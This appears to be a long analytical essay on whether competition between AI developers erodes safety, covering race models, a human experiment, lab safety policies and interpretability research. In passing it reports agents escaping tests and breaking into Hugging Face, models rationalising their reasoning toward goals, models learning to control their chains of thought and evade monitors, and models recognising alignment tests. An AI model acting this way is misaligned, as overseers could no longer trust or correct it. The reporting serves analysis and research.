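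Some safety work puts a developer at little or no disadvantage. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Other precautions, such as waiting until researchers can explain a model's behaviour, consist mainly of delay, and better methods can't remove the disadvantage of waiting. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that disadvantage must be small before bitter rivals will accept it. If five such rivals know nobody's capabilities, including their own, they choose full safety only when μ is at least 5, meaning that the full range of possible skill affects the race at least five times as much as dropping every precaution.

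More productive safety research can also make laboratories race harder, because they have less to fear from speed. This happened in most of the cases that Gan calculated, and it cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every laboratory must devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories raised the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from their customers. The risk still fell from 75 to 54 per cent, and it would have fallen to 4 per cent if the laboratories had also agreed on a common speed.

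Weakening the conflict between safety and speed makes the race safer but does not stop it. The argument about a race would fail at this step only if nearly all the precautions that matter benefited developers enough to make up for the delay they caused.

### A race without a single winner

Models of AI races mostly assume that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this assumption because real AI development need not follow that pattern. So far it hasn't, since OpenAI reached the public first with ChatGPT but Anthropic had overtaken it commercially by 2026.

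In the contest with five firms, if D stays at 1 but a safe winner takes 0.6 of the prize and the other four get 0.1 each, the risk falls from 29 to 20 per cent. If all five shared the prize equally, none would have any reason to hurry. A Windfall Clause, an advance promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits, would move the industry towards such sharing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses the idea with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which sharing amounts to lower enmity. Conversely, Polborn found that if a small technical advantage is decisive enough, the players abandon all restraint, even if they value victory far less than they fear disaster.

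Gan tried to measure how much of the race is due to the prize for arriving first. In the main calculation, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083. (A hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.) Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold, and another 0.005 is there because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it creates. The prize accounts for the remaining 0.075. If arriving first mattered half as much, the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent.

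The prize looks like nearly the whole problem partly because of how the calculation was set up. Gan assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, then made the prize strong enough to explain that share. The result also depends on the order of the steps. If Gan first removes the prize and then makes laboratories count all the danger they create, the prize explains 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and coordination. In the reverse order, it explains 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. The prize is then no longer the larger cause.

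Open publication would remove both causes in Gan's model. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger that its research created. In practice, publication involves delays and also reaches foreign rivals, so this is mainly a thought experiment.

The length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated a population of teams that develop AI either safely or unsafely and tend to copy whoever earns more. An unsafe team works s times as fast, but with probability p a setback wipes out its earnings. When the final prize is near and much larger than everything the teams earn along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds.

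A pair of unsafe teams reaches the prize s times as fast as a safe pair but has a probability p of losing it, so the unsafe pair does worse when p is above 1 − 1/s. But when an unsafe team meets a safe one, the unsafe team takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When p is between them, all teams would be better off if all were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. Above 78 per cent, teams choose to be safe without being told to. Below 33 per cent, they earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm there.

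That last conclusion holds only for the developers, because welfare here means the teams' average earnings. A 30 per cent chance of a setback might be worth taking for a developer but terrible for everybody else. The result for long races is more reassuring, because steady earnings count for more when the prize is remote, and safe teams prevail as long as setbacks or inspections are likely enough. A developer that expects to rely on its current products for years therefore has more reason to be careful than one that expects AGI soon.

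Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the prize altogether. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends the profits of both. If the danger is low, both firms race for ever. If it is high, they choose pacing, which means deliberately limiting their speed without stopping altogether. In between, either outcome can last. This resembles a stag hunt, a game in which restraint is each side's best choice if it trusts the other to show restraint too. (Whether rival states are in the same position is a separate question.)

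Firms prefer pacing to racing only when racing is very dangerous. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 6 per cent a year, and that safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by 3 percentage points a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, they are better off pacing only if racing carries the equivalent of a constant annual hazard of 3 per cent or more. These firms would still race if the chance of losing control of AI were 2 per cent a year, which would alarm almost anyone, because they count only their own profits as a loss. If they also counted the lives at stake, they would slow down at a much lower level of risk.

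In this model, secrecy is dangerous because a firm that hides its capabilities until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating on a mutual slowdown more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities makes a race safer, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Developers today release models several times a year and watch each other closely, so openness probably helps them restrain one another. If recursive self-improvement shortened the last stretch of the race to weeks, developers might have no time to respond, and knowing that a rival was close behind could then do more harm than good.

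### Customers and courts

As Brundage objected, customers may reward developers for safety, and courts can also make developers pay for damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

The contest with five firms supports them. If D, the damage that all firms suffer, stays at 1 and only the firm whose system failed pays an added penalty of 1, in lost customers or damages, the risk falls from 29 to 17 per cent. Adding 1 to D instead lowers the risk only to 21 per cent. A firm can avoid the private penalty completely by being careful, but its caution only partly protects it from the common damage, which it suffers even when a rival causes it.

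Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out how large the penalty should be. In their model, a firm can deploy a new AI system now or spend a period testing it first. A firm without rivals chooses the right moment if the share of the total harm it pays for equals its profit's share of the total benefit. If customers gain three times as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. Full liability would make it deploy too late, because it would receive only a quarter of the benefit.

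With two firms, setting liability at the right level is no longer enough. If the first to deploy keeps a larger share of the market, both may deploy before they have tested properly. Some firms rush only because they expect their rival to. The danger of rushing is greater if the two firms' systems are similar, since a firm whose own system is safe then has to expect that its rival's is safe too and will compete for the same customers.

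But Choi and colleagues also found cases in which competition makes firms too slow. When testing reveals little and the two systems are alike, each firm would rather let the other deploy first and learn from what happens. As a system becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from rushing to waiting, and finally neither deploys. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of how people behave in such races, notes that economists had already found that competition can either stimulate innovation or discourage it.

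The model by Choi and colleagues is the best theoretical case that competition is compatible with safety, but it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and that the system then does no further harm. People worried about loss of control reject this assumption. It is realistic for most faults, but nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped control, and a penalty deters less if there may be no court left to impose it.

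Customers also reward only what they can observe. Grey and Segerie point to recommendation algorithms, where healthy market competition did not prevent the spread of addictive content. People kept using the products, so companies had no commercial reason to change them. Similarly, an AI system that works perfectly in the office but would fail in a situation that has not yet arisen sells just as well as one that would handle that situation safely. Competition should reduce the everyday errors that buyers complain about, but it gives developers much less reason to look for a fault that would appear only once.

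## Does competition lower safety standards in practice?

In theory, a competitor can gain by being slightly less careful than its rivals. The evidence on whether people and companies behave this way comes from one experiment, a role-playing game and several years of company decisions. The company decisions matter most but are the hardest to interpret, because managers always had concerns besides their rivals.

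### A race for a few pounds

The Anh Han's simulations showed when unsafe teams take over a race. Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested the idea on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online and paired them, and each player represented a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won £2, and tied players shared it.

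A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. The chance was half as high for a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds.

The rules give each player an incentive to be slightly less safe than the other. In the 90 per cent group, over a game of nine rounds (the average length), two players who always choose Safe earn £1.18 each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 14 pence each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk, and can expect £1.99.

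Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and players' general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. In a 10 per cent group added later, the figure was 64 per cent. So raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 per cent lowered Unsafe play by only about eight percentage points.

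The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players whose own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more inclined to choose Unsafe.

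Both findings are weaker than the title suggests. The researchers had registered in advance a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect of falling behind is significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it appears only when both players had just chosen Safe.

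The rules may also explain the effect of falling behind. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and an Unsafe move always earned more in the round when it was played. A player who expected to lose therefore had little reason to play Safe, whether or not they were afraid of losing. In a real race, a company that is behind is still at risk, because its system could cause a disaster too.

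A more basic limitation is that no group played without a rival, so the experiment can show how people react to a competitor's choices, but not whether competition makes them less careful. The stakes were also tiny, since the bonus for the whole session was capped at £5. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt outsiders. People might take more care when other people's lives are at risk than when only their own bonus is, or less care because others would suffer the harm.

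The experiment provides stronger evidence that players copy their rivals than that they are reckless, and copying can lead to either safe or unsafe play. In simulations that Fernández Domingos and Han built to explain their results, players could adopt the rule "start Safe, then copy the rival". When selection strongly favoured the highest-earning strategies, this rule prevailed at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, while "start Unsafe, then copy the rival" prevailed at 60 per cent.

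A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions over a series of simulated years. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races destabilised the simulated world and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, though the agreements players reached were often fragile. But the game's rules determine how dangerous racing is, people involved in creating the game also drew the lessons from it, and they didn't compare it with a version without rivals.

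### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have published safety commitments, so outsiders can see when they change them. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework, a policy that states which safeguards a company will have in place at each level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. If capabilities got ahead of safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop until the safeguards caught up.

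The promise did not depend on what other companies did, but from October 2024 a footnote allowed an exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, made this exception the basis of the policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry list on its own. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then without restoring the original promise. On 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current.

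The two lists differ most for the most capable systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold at AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Under the industry list, a developer with such a system should make a strong case that neither the best-funded states nor its own chief executive could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's list for itself consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, regular checks on how its models behave, better testing of its safeguards, and published reports with outside review. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

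An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will still hold back a model that passes this threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
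| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though it is not in the appendix, and it describes what people who worry about a race have in mind. The first row resembles the result by Armstrong and colleagues that a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The top developers are about a month apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to be in the situation the first row describes.

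Two provisions soften this. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. And if it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that rivals already create, it must publish what it knows about their safeguards and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors. So if Anthropic does lower its standards because of competition, the public should at least learn why.

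Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, the requirements for more capable models might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

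Competition explains only part of this. A developer with no rivals would face the same ambiguous tests and the same hackers. But under the original policy, a company that could not meet a requirement was supposed to stop, and a developer without rivals could have waited for better tests or for government help. Competition made waiting look pointless because, as Anthropic put it, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". When the new version came out, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead.

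That argument is sound if a pause by one company would achieve nothing. But in Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory still produced about a quarter of the benefit. Anthropic also gave up its promise before the promise had been tested. It wrote that the situation in which it would have to pause alone had "not yet arisen", though it thought this likely enough to prepare for.

Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, expressed concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, warned in *TIME* that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Giving up firm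 thresholds is a real loss, because even if a threshold is in slightly the wrong place, employees and journalists can tell when the company has crossed it.

### OpenAI's rules and its testing

OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had said in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

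An exception like this doesn't prove that a company has lowered its standards. It can support safety, because a company that matches its rivals' behaviour gives them a reason to be careful. But these clauses depend on the least careful developer. If four companies have strong safeguards and a fifth does not, the fifth can release the others from their obligations. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage more than Anthropic's appendix does, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

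By contrast, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, typically when that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's leaders have since spoken of the arrival of AGI, and Anthropic has a commercial lead and a reputation for caution, yet OpenAI is still competing with it. The wording allows this, since OpenAI can judge that a rival's values are incompatible or that OpenAI itself is ahead. Still, it is hard to imagine a clearer occasion to use the clause.

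Companies' safety practices are harder to compare than their promises because companies rarely publish how long they test their models. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), a *Financial Times* article, reports that some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. People who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said they had six months. The newspaper attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals.

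OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer for automated tests, since a computer can run ten thousand test questions overnight. But automation does not help much with dangers nobody has thought of yet, and one of the GPT-4 testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work.

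The testers were anonymous, and GPT-4's six months of testing may have been unusually long, so the comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the trend. Even so, the comparison is the most direct evidence that a leading developer shortened its safety work as competition increased.

### Delays that companies imposed on themselves

Competition does not always prevail, and several companies have held a model back while their rivals were close. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, because it wanted to run more safety tests and could not recall the model once it was out. It released the model in early August. A year later it delayed training runs after its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face.

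The second delay is weak evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI had just had a serious security failure that gave it strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and make repairs. The delay does show that an accident can outweigh the pressure to keep up with competitors. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from internal tests.

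Anthropic acted more deliberately in November 2026, making three decisions that news reports tended to conflate. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. It limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks.

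The chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, since the delay is longer than Anthropic's estimated lead over OpenAI. Anthropic could also extend the delay if it had not made satisfactory progress by January.

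Reassigning staff may set Anthropic back more than delaying the release of its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

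The appendix on competitors did not obviously require any of this, because Anthropic was not clearly ahead and had no strong evidence that all its rivals were careful. So the company did more than it had promised, which counts against the view that it gave up restraint when it dropped the promise.

But Anthropic had reasons besides safety to pause. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Johnson adds that voters had just shown their hostility to AI in the midterm elections, and thinks the pause was partly meant to nudge other companies to call for a wider halt.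 Such pressure can make a company safer, but it depends on public attention.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after it announced the delay. Perhaps investors valued a safer product or thought that six weeks would make little difference to profits. But some may have bought shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading isn't enough to show whether restraint costs a company little money, but it casts doubt on the idea that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

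In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called Amodei's announcement a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the delays companies have accepted so far are too short by a factor of fifty or more, and they show only that competition allows a few weeks of caution.

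### Was competition the cause?

Safety standards can fall for reasons unrelated to competition. Some of Anthropic's changes look like corrections. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, after concluding that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had assumed. In the same revision it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, since those attackers mattered little for the dangers the standard was meant to address.

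Each of these changes made the policy easier to comply with, and Anthropic gave a plausible technical reason for each that did not mention competitors. But it made the last change in the same month that it first had to apply the standard. A company in a hurry has a motive to find such reasons convincing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a change fixes a real flaw in the policy or the stated reason is an excuse.

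For the same model with the same risks, Anthropic promises in the appendix to delay if it is far ahead, but not if a careless rival is close. Only the competition differs between the two cases, so better knowledge of the risks can't explain the difference. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. These clauses are the clearest evidence that competition lowers the standards companies are willing to commit to, although we can't tell from them what the companies would do if they faced that choice.

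Amodei's proposals give a rough measure of how much competition lowers safety standards. He wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build its successor. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days that his company, Anthropic, will try on its own. Some of the gap may be ordinary caution about a first trial, but fear of falling behind is the obvious explanation for most of it.

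OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came close to being a natural experiment on the effect of competition. Google had already built capable chatbots but had been reluctant to offer them to the public. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its reviews and "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. No law had changed in the meantime, and researchers had not discovered that chatbots were safer than they had thought. The timing is hard to explain without the rivalry, although ChatGPT had also shown Google that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which lowered the risk to its reputation.

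Anthropic's first model has a similar history. The company trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it did not want to speed up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, and *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The release was consistent with Anthropic's reasoning, since a release does less to accelerate a race that others have already accelerated. It also means that a rival's launch ended a year of restraint, even though no one at Anthropic had to care less about safety for that to happen.

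Competition has raised standards too. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he encourages this through hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. He also says that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real".

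The two kinds of competition probably affect different precautions. Companies copied documents and classifiers, which Anthropic found it could provide at reasonable cost. But they made their promises to wait conditional, and a company that waits lets its rivals pass it.

The lack of regulation, often offered as an alternative explanation, works together with competition. If a law made every developer wait 90 days, none would fall behind, and Anthropic would have no reason to stop at 14. Anthropic's three reasons are connected in the same way. It had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments to bind every developer before the expensive safeguards became necessary. But the test results were ambiguous and governments did not act, which left Anthropic competing with close rivals under a promise that only it had made.

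## How far does understanding of AI lag behind its capabilities?

Anthropic tested its own models' biological knowledge and still could not say whether the models were dangerous. A developer can be this unsure about its own product because understanding an AI system involves several abilities: explaining how a model works inside, predicting how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried, and forecasting what the next model will be able to do.

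People can predict what something will do without being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they could use it sensibly because they had seen its effects in millions of patients. AI developers could also manage without an explanation if a model's behaviour in tests were a good guide to its behaviour afterwards. The lack of an explanation is therefore most dangerous when prediction is poor too.

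### Explaining how a model works

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". To train a language model, a computer has it guess the next word of a text, measures how wrong the guess was, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next guess. It repeats this step on a vast scale. Engineers write the procedure, but nobody chooses what the numbers end up representing. Researchers can find small mechanisms in the finished model, much as neuroscientists find them in a brain, but Pachocki says nobody can fully describe what the whole system does.

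The small mechanisms inside language models have recently become much easier to interpret. These models contain neurons, units that respond more or less strongly depending on the text so far. Many researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

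Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, put the figure far higher in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately and calls them poles. In Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, roughly 90 per cent of the poles seem to have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures make sense once researchers watch them develop. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

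Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron they studied responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of a Gospel. The connection is the name "John", which the neuron adds in both cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

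These findings are less complete than they sound. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if even 2 to 4 per cent were unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

A bigger difficulty is that neurons work together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model predicted text almost as well using only a small share of its neurons on each word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone who labelled every neuron correctly would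 still have to work out what they all do together, and that task grows with the model.

The practical uses so far are modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, generally with better results than a keyword search but worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model, and helped explain why most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem only to hide it. This last result matters because a developer who relied on such a method would overestimate its model's safety. But finding a planted behaviour is easier than establishing that a new model has no harmful tendencies, which nobody can yet do by reading neurons.

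### Predicting what a model will do

Generalisation is how a model applies its training to situations the training did not cover. The agent that went to where the coin used to be generalised badly. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold a load it has never carried, but AI developers cannot calculate how a model will behave in a new situation, so they train it to behave well and then check whether it does.

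He describes two ways of training for good behaviour. In the first, another AI system usually judges the model's actions against written principles, and the model earns rewards for following them. This works well on average but depends on which situations come up in training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face respected the boundary against deceiving people into helping them, but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

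The second method uses the text from which a model first learns. Developers add examples of good conduct or steer the model towards the decent characters already in the text. But when they later train the model to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn to bend its decent-sounding thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal, as people do when they rationalize. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

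Because neither method is reliable, checking matters a great deal. OpenAI has checked its models mainly by reading their chains of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI rewards good answers but tries not to reward or punish the working itself. If it punished bad plans in the working, the model could learn to stop writing them down while still carrying them out. Without that punishment, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there.

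But Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this check less and less. Models now interact with people, other AI systems and software tools while they reason, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so some of their written reasoning comes under pressure after all. The models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

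METR's *Notes* contain some evidence for the second of these trends. Researchers gave four reasoning models a little training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning, and the models' success rate at controlling it on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. This ability would undermine monitoring, but monitoring has not failed yet. The success rate is still low, and in August 2025 METR had found that models from three leading companies all struggled to evade monitors.

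Tests are becoming less informative as well. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI investigators explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. A model may behave well on an alignment test only because it recognises the test.

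Models' behaviour may still be improving. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the problems with monitoring may be solvable. He hopes to combine the written reasoning with direct readings of a model's internal activity, and the research on neurons could help with those readings. But if a developer sees fewer failures while its checks get weaker, it can't be sure how much of the improvement is real.

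### How fast capabilities are growing

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is one of the best measures of AI developers' progress, but they have usually kept it secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published it for OpenAI's models in November. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50 per cent gives 0.69 and one of 25 per cent gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these values over many words, and a lower loss means better predictions.

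*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave the correct next word used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

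Part of the sevenfold difference comes from comparing a burst of progress in pretraining with an unusually slow period, so the difference does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, was catching up. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time through other kinds of training. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

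Broader measures show a smaller acceleration that began earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around when reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If the new reasoning training caused both speed-ups, they provide little evidence about whether AI is already accelerating its own development.

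According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled person a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

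However, an hour of work by an agent is not equivalent to an hour of work by a researcher. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with these figures, because computing power and the work that is hardest to automate will limit it. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

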